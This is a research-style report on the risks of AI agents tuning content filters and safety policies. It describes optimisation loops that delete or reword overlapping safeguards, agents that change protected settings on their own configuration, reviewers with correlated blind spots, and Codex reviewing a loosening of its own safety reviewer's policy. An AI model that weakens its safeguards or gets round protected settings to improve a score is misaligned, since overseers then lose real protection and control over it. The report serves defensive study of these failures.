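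The team examined how much a safeguard had to reduce task success before its removal passed the test. They allowed four steps and made the owner fail to reply in some tasks. Only the rule about asking the owner now reduced task success, by an amount the team could control. They also varied the number of tasks in each comparison.

| Task success lost to the safeguard | Unprotected loops, 20 tasks | Unprotected loops, 40 tasks | Unprotected loops, 120 tasks |
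|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Not run | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 8% | Not run | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 15% | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Not run |

More test data let the loops delete safeguards whose removal brought smaller gains, even though more data usually makes a decision safer. The five-win threshold roughly explains this effect. Five tasks are 25% of a batch of 20, 12.5% of a batch of 40 and about 4% of a batch of 120, so a larger batch can confirm a smaller gain. The 120-task results are less certain than the others because those batches repeated tasks from a pool of 60. Counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances.

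The drawback of a safeguard in a content filter is that it also blocks some harmless content. Filter test sets often have hundreds or thousands of examples, enough to confirm even a small fall in these false positives. Suppose a broad rule against weapons research also blocks many students' questions. If another rule blocked the same harmful examples in the test set, the broad rule would be among the first an agent removed.

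### What a harm check misses

Some acceptance rules also checked for harm. One rejected any version that caused new harm in the batch's trap tasks. Another, a much larger audit, ran each new version 120 times on trap tasks and rejected it if it caused any new harm or its harm rate exceeded 5%. The table gives results for DeepSeek in AppWorld, with six loops for each rule. The last column shows how often a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, misused a login when following the final instructions.

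| Acceptance rule | Unprotected loops | Average final margin | Misuse by the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks solved | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| More tasks solved, no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| More tasks solved, 120-run harm audit | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| More tasks solved, each safeguard removed in turn | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Significance test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

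The 120-run audit kept all six loops safe under DeepSeek, but five ended with a margin of 1. The audit failed only where safeguards overlapped. In a version of OpsSim where only one rule blocked each trap, it rejected all 23 deletions that the simple rule accepted and kept every safeguard.

Losing the overlap caused harm when the model changed. To exclude harm that already existed, So and colleagues compared only final versions that were still safe under DeepSeek. When Qwen3-30B followed these versions, the ones from loops without the significance test led to misuse in 30% of runs, compared with 0.4% for the ones from loops with the test.

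Either the owner labels or the login comparison was enough for DeepSeek, but Qwen3-30B depended mainly on the labels. Qwen3-30B misused logins in 2 of 200 runs with the labels and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 with the labels alone, and in 89 of 200 without the labels. Two safeguards that are interchangeable for one model may therefore not be interchangeable for another model.

AI coding tools can lose safeguards in a similar way. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had models revise short programs ten times. Asked to simplify one program, a model deleted the function that checked users' input. The security scanners reported nothing because a second protection, in the database query, remained. When the researchers rejected every edit that a scanner flagged, 20.8% of programs gained hidden security problems, compared with 12.5% without a check. The sample was small,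 so the rise could be chance, and a language model judged which problems were hidden. But the scanner clearly didn't solve the problem. A fuller system that locked named safeguards, limited the size of edits and learned from rejected ones cut the figure to 2.1%.

In contrast, *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) reports a project in which researchers disabled five safety mechanisms in an agent system one at a time, and each removal made between two and 15 of the 43 tests fail. This is consistent with the OpsSim result, because the five mechanisms seem to do different jobs rather than overlap. Tests can detect a missing safeguard if some test depends on that safeguard alone.

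### Rewording a rule instead of deleting it

Most of the evidence from So and colleagues comes from safeguards they deleted on purpose. When they let a language model rewrite the instructions freely and asked it to make them less work to follow, it rarely deleted a whole safeguard and usually weakened the checks inside one instead. One proposal changed the rule to check the account after signing in to a rule to check only when the note's owner was "uncertain or not clearly you". The agent then made the check only when it already suspected a problem. With that rule as the only safeguard, it misused logins in 63% of trap tasks, up from 38% with the original wording.

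The acceptance rules in these loops let through ten edits to safety text, seven of which relaxed a check. The ten edits raised success on new tasks by 7.5 points on average, so there was a real reason to keep them. A content policy could weaken in the same way if "block instructions for making explosives" became "block instructions clearly intended for making explosives". No rule would be missing, but a request that hid its purpose would be more likely to get through.

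An AI judge with a veto might have caught many of these edits. When So and colleagues replayed the decisions, they found that a judge told what the four safeguards were would have blocked 27 of the 29 edits that relaxed a check, including all seven that the loops had accepted. It would also have allowed the three accepted edits that relaxed nothing. However, a second AI judge had classified the 29 edits as relaxing a check, and the researchers confirmed its verdicts only for the accepted edits.

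The judge did much worse on edits from GEPA, an existing tool that rewrites prompts to improve a score. It flagged 17 of GEPA's 45 rewrites of the login rules, but only two of those 17 relaxed a check, and 13 made a rule stricter. It also missed the edits that led to misused logins. In two of three GEPA runs, the tool left every login rule intact but turned the template for notes into an instruction to sign in with the stored details. DeepSeek still followed the rules and did no harm, but Qwen3-30B misused logins in two of 40 runs with one edited version and five of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original instructions. These are few events from only three GEPA runs, but they show how a new sentence elsewhere can weaken a safeguard without changing its text.

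### Freezing the safety text

One remedy is to prevent the loop from changing the safety text. In four free-rewriting loops, the team restored the original safety text before testing each new version. The final versions solved 72.5% of harmless tasks on average, more than under any other acceptance rule used with free rewriting. None caused harm under DeepSeek, and misuse under Qwen3-30B was 1.9%. So the agent still found useful changes elsewhere when the safeguards were frozen.

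In the three-step version of OpsSim, the team froze only the rule about asking the owner. All six loops stayed protected, though task success was 5 percentage points lower, and the loops deleted burdensome safeguards around the frozen rule. This worked because the researchers already knew which rule mattered most. A company would have to work that out for its own policy, and edits elsewhere can still make frozen text ineffective, as happened in the GEPA runs and with the tip against extra account checks.

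Telling the tuning agent not to edit the frozen rules would be a weak way to protect them. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) gave agents a tool for changing their own settings and made requests that a protected setting blocked. With no protection, an OpenAI model saved a change to a protected setting in 25 of 72 cases. A prompt that listed the protected settings by name stopped every request that used those names. When requests described only the desired result, the model still changed a protected setting in 10 of 36 cases, compared with 8 of 36 without the prompt.

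A software check that refused the change did far better. Across 167 cases with two models, the agents tried to change a protected setting in 65 and never succeeded. Hossain and Mahmud counted attempts because an absence of harmful changes doesn't by itself show that a safeguard works. In another of their evaluations, the agents made no harmful changes, but they had never tried to make any. An agent with command-line access could still bypass the software check by editing the settings file directly, so a company that freezes part of a filter's policy would have to block every way an agent could edit the file.

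*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a study of a simulated robot, also concludes that safety facts the agent's tools cannot detect need protection. Its self-improvement loop already required each new version of the agent to complete more tasks without becoming less safe. For a content filter, harms too rare to appear in the test set are the closest equivalent to these undetectable facts.

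### Removing each safeguard in turn

The other remedy is to test what would happen if a safeguard failed. Before accepting an edit to the safety text, the loop removes each remaining safeguard in turn and checks that the others still keep harm at or below 5%. In the bank example, this test would reject the deletion of rule A, because removing rule B as well would let the fraud through.

In AppWorld, this rule kept all six loops protected without lowering task success relative to the simple rule. It used about as much computing as the 120-run audit but left more safeguards in place in all six matched loops. In three-step OpsSim, it again kept every loop protected, but it did so by keeping three safeguards that interfered with harmless tasks. The final versions completed 65% of those tasks, compared with 100% under the simple rule. A filter with several broad rules against the same harm could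 similarly produce more false positives.

A test that removes whole rules doesn't show whether an edit has weakened a rule's wording. In all three free-rewriting loops that used this test, an edit weakened the login comparison and still passed. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a method that could help. A separate AI agent writes plausible faulty versions of a prompt, and the developers count how many fail at least one test. For a filter policy, those versions could contain the qualifiers and exceptions that a careless editor might add.

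Tests that remove one rule at a time can also miss problems that arise from combinations. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for edits to an agent's memory, instructions and tools that were safe alone but unsafe together. They found 43 such pairs, and 18 unsafe sets of three in which every smaller combination was safe. In their example, one edit adds Bob to a group that may use bank accounts, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Neither edit does harm without the other. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since a policy with 50 rules has 50 single removals but 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three.

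*Gate presence is not a safety invariant*, by Kumar, Talreja and Jha, proposes a less resource-intensive check called a semantic floor. According to So and colleagues, it tests whether an edited safeguard still behaves like a reference version, not only whether the safeguard is present. That should catch a rule that still has its heading but no longer works. In a simulated projection by So and colleagues, the agent never became unprotected under a floor requiring only that each new version stay protected, but its margin still fell to 1. The projection does not show how Kumar's full method would perform in a real system.

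### How far these results carry over to content filters

Neither simulation involved judging content, and each had one kind of harm and four safeguards. The loops proposed a deletion at every step to stress-test the acceptance rules, so they can't show how often a tuning agent would delete a rule unprompted. The largest effects after a model change came from weak models. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of harmless AppWorld tasks, and the gap of about 30 percentage points shrank to 2.5 with two stronger OpenAI models.

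Of the 177 predictions that So and colleagues registered before the relevant tests, 113 held, 49 failed, nine held in part and six could not be scored. Seven of the 14 tests behind the main claims held. The failures did not reverse those claims, and some effects were stronger than predicted, but the exact thresholds deserve less confidence than the general pattern. The team also developed its explanation of chance deletions after an earlier prediction failed to replicate.

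A model's default behavior can sometimes hide the loss of a rule. When the researchers removed a customer-service rule about asking for confirmation, DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes it made. The CoPE team found that language models already have a general concept of hate speech, so content filters may be especially prone to this problem. Deleting a hate-speech rule might change few decisions until the company switched to a model with a different concept of hate speech.

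The advertising study by Wu and colleagues provides the closest evidence from a real content policy. Removing the experts' section on financial claims lowered F1 sharply, but removing their section on misleading advertisements lowered it only slightly. The other sections, or the model's own knowledge, may have covered most misleading advertisements. F1 can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether the model missed more harms. When the study's policy-writing agent merges duplicate rules, it could also remove overlap that another model would need.

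### A removal test for a real filter

A company could begin with one kind of harm, such as financial fraud, and remove each rule from its policy in turn. For each version, it would count missed harms and false positives separately. If removing a rule changes neither count, the rule may overlap with another, duplicate what the model already does, or cover content that the test set lacks.

Those explanations call for different responses. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), a study of access rules for AI agents, reports that 21 of the deliberate faults that tests missed deleted a check on a user's role. Some deletions made no difference because another part of the rule always had the same effect. Others would have mattered only for combinations that no test included. An engineer can prove that a check is redundant in ordinary code, but when a language model reads the policy, whether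 checks overlap may depend on which model it is.

The test set therefore needs some content that breaks only one rule and some that breaks several. Two public benchmarks offer a starting point. *SafePyramid* (2026) requires a filter to identify every rule that a conversation violates, and *GMP* (2026) covers content with several violations at once. The company could also follow *Persona Guardrail*, which combines a fixed set of clear cases, a set of attacks and difficult cases, and a sample of live traffic.

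Researchers could then have a tuning agent edit the policy twice, each time under a different acceptance test. The first test would reject any edit that increased missed harms. The second would do the same, but would also test the policy with each remaining rule removed in turn. Researchers would then run both final policies on several filter models and compare how much harmful content got through. If the second policy did no better, the extra testing would have little value for content filters. If it missed much less harm under a new model, companies would have good reason to keep overlapping rules that look useless today.

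The amount of testing would be manageable for a small filter. With 40 rules and 2,000 examples, testing the removal of each rule takes 80,000 classifications, and testing the removal of every pair takes 1.56 million. The removal test also works only where rules overlap. If only one rule blocks a harm, removing it will always fail the test, so the agent could not edit that part of the policy at all. The company would then have to add a second safeguard or have people edit that rule.

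### After a model change

A filter can lose much of its protection even when nobody edits it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested linear probes, which work on the main model's internal signals and are similar to the first stage of Anthropic's filter. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the main model with a later version without changing the probe.

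In 10 of 18 comparisons, the probe flagged at least twice as large a share of harmless prompts after the model changed. In the worst case, the share rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Most of these 10 comparisons involved turning a raw model into a chat model, which is a bigger change than many upgrades. But when one chat version of Mistral 7B replaced another, the share of harmful prompts the probe detected fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

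A common test, which measures how often a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, would have missed both failures. This ranking score fell by less than 0.01 in each case, because the probes still put prompts in nearly the right order even though the scores had shifted relative to the threshold. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on both a standing set of examples and a fresh set, and counting the requests whose outcome has changed. That would expose such a shift, but a masked deletion would change almost no outcomes until another safeguard failed.

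In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, the reset brought the false positive rate back to about 1% without any new labels. It did not guarantee the old level of detection, and the probes then caught between 35% and 72% of harmful prompts, depending on the model and dataset. The company also has to rerun its labelled harmful examples after each model update to learn what the filter now lets through.

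## Biases that pass from the agent into the filter, and whether a second AI catches them

A tuning agent makes many decisions that no test settles, including which complaints describe a real mistake, what an exception should cover, which new examples to write and which old labels to correct. If the agent has a bias, such as reading one dialect as more aggressive than another, each of these decisions can pass it into the filter.

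### How one agent's judgement becomes everyone's rule

Suppose people complain that a filter blocks friendly insults. The agent tuning it accepts most of the complaints about posts in standard English, but it mistakes many of the posts in African American English for real abuse. It writes an exception for "playful teasing between friends" with three examples, all in standard English. It then looks through the test set for mislabelled jokes and corrects only the standard English ones. The filter's score rises, partly because the labels now match the agent's reading. Each step looks reasonable to someone who checks it separately.

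The outcome also depends on whose standard the agent uses to decide what is a false positive. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared how 863 registered users, the AI system and the professional moderators of a US publisher's site judged the same real comments from that site. The users would have published about two-thirds of the uncivil comments. Their choices were closer to the AI system's than to the professionals', and the disagreement was greatest on hate speech. An agent that treats users' complaints as correct would therefore probably produce a more permissive filter than one that follows professional moderators.

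A human moderator with the same bias affects only their own cases, and the company can notice when colleagues decide similar cases differently. A biased filter rule applies to every matching item, and because the filter makes the same mistake each time, there are no conflicting decisions to reveal the bias.

### Filters that treat dialects and languages differently

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) studied filters for image generators in *Not Safe for All*. They started with 4,616 image requests in Standard American English, about half of them harmful, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five other English dialects. This gave 23,080 new versions with the same content. The table shows how two of the filters handled four of those dialects.

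| | Standard American | African American | Chicano | Indian | Jamaican |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests flagged by NSFW-T, an open classifier | 15.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| Harmful requests caught by OpenAI's Moderation API | 30.0% | 26.9% | 28.2% | 29.8% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T wrongly flagged speakers of Chicano English almost three times as often as speakers of the standard variety. OpenAI's filter, by contrast, missed more harmful requests in most dialects. To check whether the filters were just reacting to unusual text, the team added random typos to the standard requests until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point.

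The team also retrained a classifier of NSFW-T's type on different mixtures of examples. When all the examples were in Standard American English, average accuracy was 95%, but accuracy for the worst-served group was 68%. When at least 1% of the examples came from other dialects, the average difference in false positives fell below 0.2 percentage points. An agent that writes training data might therefore avoid much of this bias by including a few examples from each dialect. However, the same AI model wrote the dialect examples for both training and testing, so real speech would probably be harder to classify.

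An agent that leaves a dialect out of the examples it uses to train a filter may not notice the omission when it tests that filter. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related problem called preference leakage, which can occur when the model that writes synthetic training data also helps evaluate the outcome. The paper did not measure preference leakage, whose effect on safety filters is still unclear.

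Filters' error rates can differ more between languages than between dialects. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages. One of the systems, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, was given hateful statements that contained no slurs or swearing. It missed 9% of them in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters.

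The same model flagged 26% of the harmless English statements and only 20% of the Hindi ones. It missed most of the hate in Hindi, but judged by false positives alone, Hindi speakers would seem the best served. A tuning agent that responds to complaints about wrongful blocks would have little reason to look at Hindi.

A more capable model may not fix this. In nine of the languages, the two larger safety models were much better than the smallest one at ranking hateful statements above harmless ones. In Arabic and romanised Hindi they were hardly better, and all three stayed close to chance, so the gap between languages grew with capability. Sabadin and colleagues note that these models are meant to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech, so the exact error rates may not carry over.

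Studies of how chatbots respond without a separate filter disagree about how much safety varies between languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, found that safety judgements on identical prompts agreed across 12 Indic languages in only 12.8% of cases. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though the difference varied with the type of harm.

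### The swap test

A company can check its own filter for bias much as Kim, Choi and Kim did. The tester takes a labelled example, changes only the dialect, the language or the group it mentions, and checks whether the filter's decision changes. If the filter allows "My Catholic neighbour makes terrible soup", it should also allow the sentence with "Muslim" in place of "Catholic".

The test needs both harmful and harmless examples, because a filter can treat groups equally on one kind and unequally on the other. Running it on the filter before and after a tuning agent's edit shows whether the edit widened a gap between groups. An acceptance test could reject any edit that increases either kind of error for one group by more than an agreed amount, even if the average error rate improves.

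*Case as Judge* points out that a language model can give different verdicts on the same content with the same prompt, so some decisions will change by chance. The tester should therefore run each original example twice and count how often its decision changes. A version with typos, like the one Kim, Choi and Kim used, helps distinguish a reaction to dialect from a reaction to messy text.

Small tests can also make a filter seem less accurate in some languages when it isn't. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a filter had a 10% error rate in each of ten languages, a test with 100 examples per language would show a gap of about nine percentage points between the best and worst languages. A company needs about 200 examples per language to have an 80% chance of detecting that one language has a 20% error rate when the others have 10%, and about 800 if that language's rate is 15%. It needs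 that many harmful examples and that many harmless ones, so testing ten languages would take about 4,000 examples to detect the larger difference and 16,000 to detect the smaller one.

Not every swap preserves the meaning. A slur that members of a group use affectionately among themselves can be an attack when an outsider says it, so the filter should sometimes decide differently on the two versions. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compares models' decisions on such reclaimed slurs with human judgements and with the written policies the models are supposed to follow. Native speakers or members of the group should check the swapped examples. If the tuning agent wrote the swaps, its misunderstanding of a dialect could affect both the filter and the test.

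### Decisions that depend on wording

A tuning agent can also change a filter's decisions by reordering the policy's rules, without changing what they mean. *LPG* (2026) describes an experiment in which safety models received the same rules in their original order, in reverse and in random order. Depending on the model, verdicts stayed the same for 66% to 89% of examples on average. Accuracy fell by up to 7.4 percentage points, with the largest fall in a model specially trained to follow policies.

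Rewording the instructions affects some models much more than others. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports tests on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. With its original instructions, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless requests. A paraphrase cut that to 49% and raised missed harms only from 0% to 1%. The same change barely affected Qwen2.5-7B, which wrongly flagged 21% before and 24% after.

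In another of its tests, on ethical scenarios, Gemma-2-9B had to answer with one letter for "flag" and another for "do not flag". Swapping the two letters cut the model's false positives from 26% to 4% but raised its missed harms from 6% to 46%. As with Pinterest's cautious prompt, an agent told to reduce false positives could count the swap as a success.

These are small models from 2024, and newer ones may be steadier, but they aren't immune. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a Claude Haiku model judging whether another AI agent had acted safely. The agent had tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the site's terms of service. Claude Haiku called this unsafe under a policy saying that agents "must not" do something, but safe when the policy said "is prohibited from" instead.

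The remedy is to compare an agent's edit with several rewordings of the old policy that keep its meaning. If the edit cuts false positives by four percentage points, but the rewordings raise or lower them by up to five, the agent may just have found wording that happens to work well with the filter's current model. The improvement could then disappear when the company changes that model.

### Leniency towards familiar text

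A tuning agent from the same family as the main model has to judge whether the filter was right to block text that is much like its own. Several studies have found that AI judges favour such text, though the studies tested how judges choose the better answer rather than how they decide whether text is harmful.

Awuni and colleagues used judges from four families of open models, including Llama and Gemma. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements, and no model judged its own answers. The team measured how much more support a family's answers got from their own family's judge than from the other three judges. The difference was positive for all four families, ranging from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and it remained after the team accounted for human ratings of the answers.

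Familiarity seems to explain much of this. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for that reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Hiding the name of the model that wrote a text would therefore not remove the bias.

Other studies mostly agree. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human raters and with unrelated models, and found that most judges favoured models related to them. *Play Favorites* (2025) found the bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but almost none in some weaker Claude models and the opposite bias in Llama 3 8B.

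If an agent were seven percentage points more likely to label blocked outputs harmless when they came from its own model family, it would add about 70 unjustified entries to its list of false positives for every 1,000 such outputs it reviewed. Researchers could test for this bias by giving agents from several developers the same blocked outputs, along with labels from trained people, and comparing how often each agent wrongly labels its own family's outputs harmless.

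The order in which a judge sees two texts can affect its choice more than who wrote them. Reversing the order changed the judge's choice in 55.4% of the comparisons by Awuni and colleagues. An AI reviewer that compares an old policy with a new one should therefore see them in both orders.

### Errors that different developers' models share

Using another developer's model as the reviewer should reduce favouritism towards the tuning agent's model family, but it helps less if both models misunderstand the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from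 different companies.

This overlap can make a reviewer lenient even if it doesn't favor models from its own family. When the team used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers both accept something false. If their individual error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate at which both fail is

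FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the rate that independent reviewers would have, and the second is the amount that shared errors add. The team tested 15 open models on true and false factual claims, using simple classifiers trained on the models' internal signals. The average error correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

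The table applies those correlations to an invented case in which the first reviewer wrongly approves 10% of a tuning agent's bad edits.

| Second reviewer | Bad edits it approves | Error correlation | Bad edits both approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| From another family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| From the same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| From the same family but more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

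Changing families helps in this example, but the rate is still more than three times that of independent reviewers. A more accurate reviewer from the same family does slightly better than an equally accurate one from another family. In the actual tests, changing families made almost no difference. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different ones. A second way of reading the internal signals reversed the order, with 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different ones. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn more by testing particular pairs than by choosing a reviewer based on who developed it.

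Adding more reviewers does little to solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 by the same measure on the three datasets. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better.

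When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. As in content filtering, people disagree about many of the sentences in this task. But the task doesn't involve policies or harm, so the correlation for reviewers of filter edits could be higher or lower.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models shared some confident wrong answers on a small set of hard science questions, but the overlap was not statistically significant.

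### Three choices of second reviewer

The easiest second reviewer to set up is the same model in a new session. It doesn't see the first agent's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat a mistake that came from a misleading complaint or a long chain of argument. But it has the same training, so it shares any misunderstanding of a dialect or a type of harm that came from that training.

The best measurements of this arrangement come from code review at OpenAI, where the same underlying model, Codex, writes and reviews code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to code changes, compared with 53% of the comments on changes written by people. The reviewer was therefore useful even when it checked its own model's work.

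Those percentages show how often people or agents acted on the reviewer's comments, not how many bugs it missed. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in human code. Its performance also fell faster on Codex's code than on human code when it had less computing time. This may be partly because Codex's bugs are different from people's and harder to find. The test doesn't separate that explanation from a blind spot shared by Codex and the reviewer.

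OpenAI also designed the reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if it missed some real problems, because engineers ignore a tool that flags too much. This makes sense for everyday programming, but it means that a review that flags nothing is weak evidence that a change is safe. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee. For grave harms, a company that uses an AI to review filter edits would probably want fewer misses, even if that meant more false alarms.

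A different model from the same developer may share fewer blind spots with the agent. Kim, Garg and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for accuracy and other factors, two models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same developer, by about two percentage points in one dataset and seven in another. A model from another developer avoids that extra overlap, and its developer has less commercial reason to favour the first company's products. Such a model is the best of the three choices if it is similarly accurate, but results from Gorbett and colleagues suggest that it could catch only slightly more errors.

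A reviewer's instructions may matter as much as its origin. OpenAI tested its code reviewer on changes that broke known rules and on safe changes that resembled them. The reviewer found 98% of the violations with the rules written out, and 58.3% without them. Similarly, the AI judge used by So and colleagues blocked most edits that relaxed a check once it was told which safeguards to protect. A second agent like the one Musubi is testing would therefore need both the edit and a list of the rules and groups it must protect.

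Detailed instructions don't help with harms that nobody has thought to list. They also don't correct a reviewer that misreads a dialect, because it will apply the right rule to a mistaken interpretation. The swap test is a better check for such misreadings because it is based on decisions, not on anyone's opinion of the wording.

### Codex reviews a change to its own reviewer

OpenAI has publicly changed the instructions of an AI safety reviewer after the same kind of AI checked the change. When Codex asks permission to do something outside its normal limits, such as sending data to another computer, a second agent follows a written policy to decide whether to allow it. OpenAI says this reviewer "is itself a Codex agent". It judges actions rather than content, but it takes its rules from policy text, as newer safety filters do.

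In March 2026, on the code-sharing site GitHub, the user charley-oai, apparently an OpenAI engineer, proposed a change titled *Use workspace requirements for guardian prompt override*. ("Guardian" was the reviewer's name.) The change mainly let a company's administrators replace the reviewer's policy with their own, but it also edited the default policy. It lists Codex as a co-author.

The published text of *Use workspace requirements for guardian prompt override* shows three edits to that policy. One lists the kinds of data the reviewer should look for before calling a network action high-risk. Under another, using a password or other credential for a requested task counts as high-risk only if there is evidence of disclosure to an untrusted recipient or of access well beyond the task. Under the third, the reviewer should not treat normal work as destructive just because it is large or takes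 a long time.

These edits may well be sensible, since a reviewer that blocks every long job would be useless. But under the last two, fewer actions count as high-risk, so the reviewer will probably allow more of what Codex tries to do. This is like adding an exception to a content filter.

Codex reviewed successive versions of the change seven times. It made suggestions in four of the reviews and found no major issues in the other three, including the last. charley-oai then merged the change on 18 March. charley-oai has also used Codex to review another change to the same system, and Codex again found no major issues.

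The seven reviews show that Codex was willing to raise objections, but not that it could judge the effect of the new policy. The tests listed in the proposal check the code's structure, settings and formatting, and none compares how the reviewer decides cases under the old and new wording. OpenAI may have run such a comparison privately. A person, charley-oai, requested the reviews and merged the change. The public discussion shows no approval from a second person, though there may have been one.

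A more convincing check would have run both policies on the same set of permission requests, some of them dangerous, and listed each decision that changed. Someone outside the project could then have judged whether the newly allowed actions were safe. Another developer's model could have helped find the doubtful ones.

### How to tell whether two reviewers fail independently

Two good reviewers will agree on most edits, so frequent agreement is weak evidence about whether they are independent. Researchers need to know how often both approve an edit that is known to be bad.

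They could plant 400 bad edits among a larger number of good ones, covering several dialects, languages and kinds of harm. Each reviewer would judge every edit without seeing the other's verdict. Suppose each wrongly approved 40 of the bad edits. If their errors were independent, both would approve about four of the same ones, so the second reviewer would catch 90% of the bad edits the first let through. With an error correlation of 0.36, both would approve about 17 of the same ones, and the second reviewer would catch only about 58%.

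The researchers should also count the shared misses for each kind of edit, because the overall number can hide a serious weakness. Two reviewers might look independent on average and yet both approve every exception that exposes speakers of one dialect to abuse. Reviewers can also make the same errors because some edits are difficult enough to fool almost anyone. Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the models' shared errors on the main dataset. The cause makes no difference to the company, because an edit that fools both reviewers gets through either way.

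Companies often lack correct labels for real edits, but they can still detect some errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues give models two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and this shared error can be counted without knowing which claim is false.

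For a filter, the company could ask each reviewer separately whether an edit "lets more harmful content through" and whether it "does not let more harmful content through". If both reviewers answer yes to both questions, the edit would go to a person. Such shared contradictions can show that the reviewers are not independent, but their absence does not prove independence, because both reviewers could consistently give the same wrong answer. In the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, after they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the method detected 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models' written answers had accepted.

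## What human approval catches and what it misses

AI reviewers tend to share some of the tuning agent's mistakes, so a company may prefer to have a person approve each edit. That protects users only if the person rejects the bad edits. Researchers do not seem to have measured how often people catch bad edits to a content filter. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who approved AI agents' commands, reviewed AI-written code or checked an AI's answers. Code review is the best match because the reviewer has to predict what a change will do by reading it.

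### Approving without checking

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for most subscribers, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that supported the decision.

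Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers refused only six that it missed, so requiring both approvals would have blocked just under 90%.

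Anthropic had a product change to justify, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. But even if people were three times as careful with their own code, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people clearly push back when a decision is infrequent and they care about the result. Filter edits could get the same attention if reviewers saw only a few a day.

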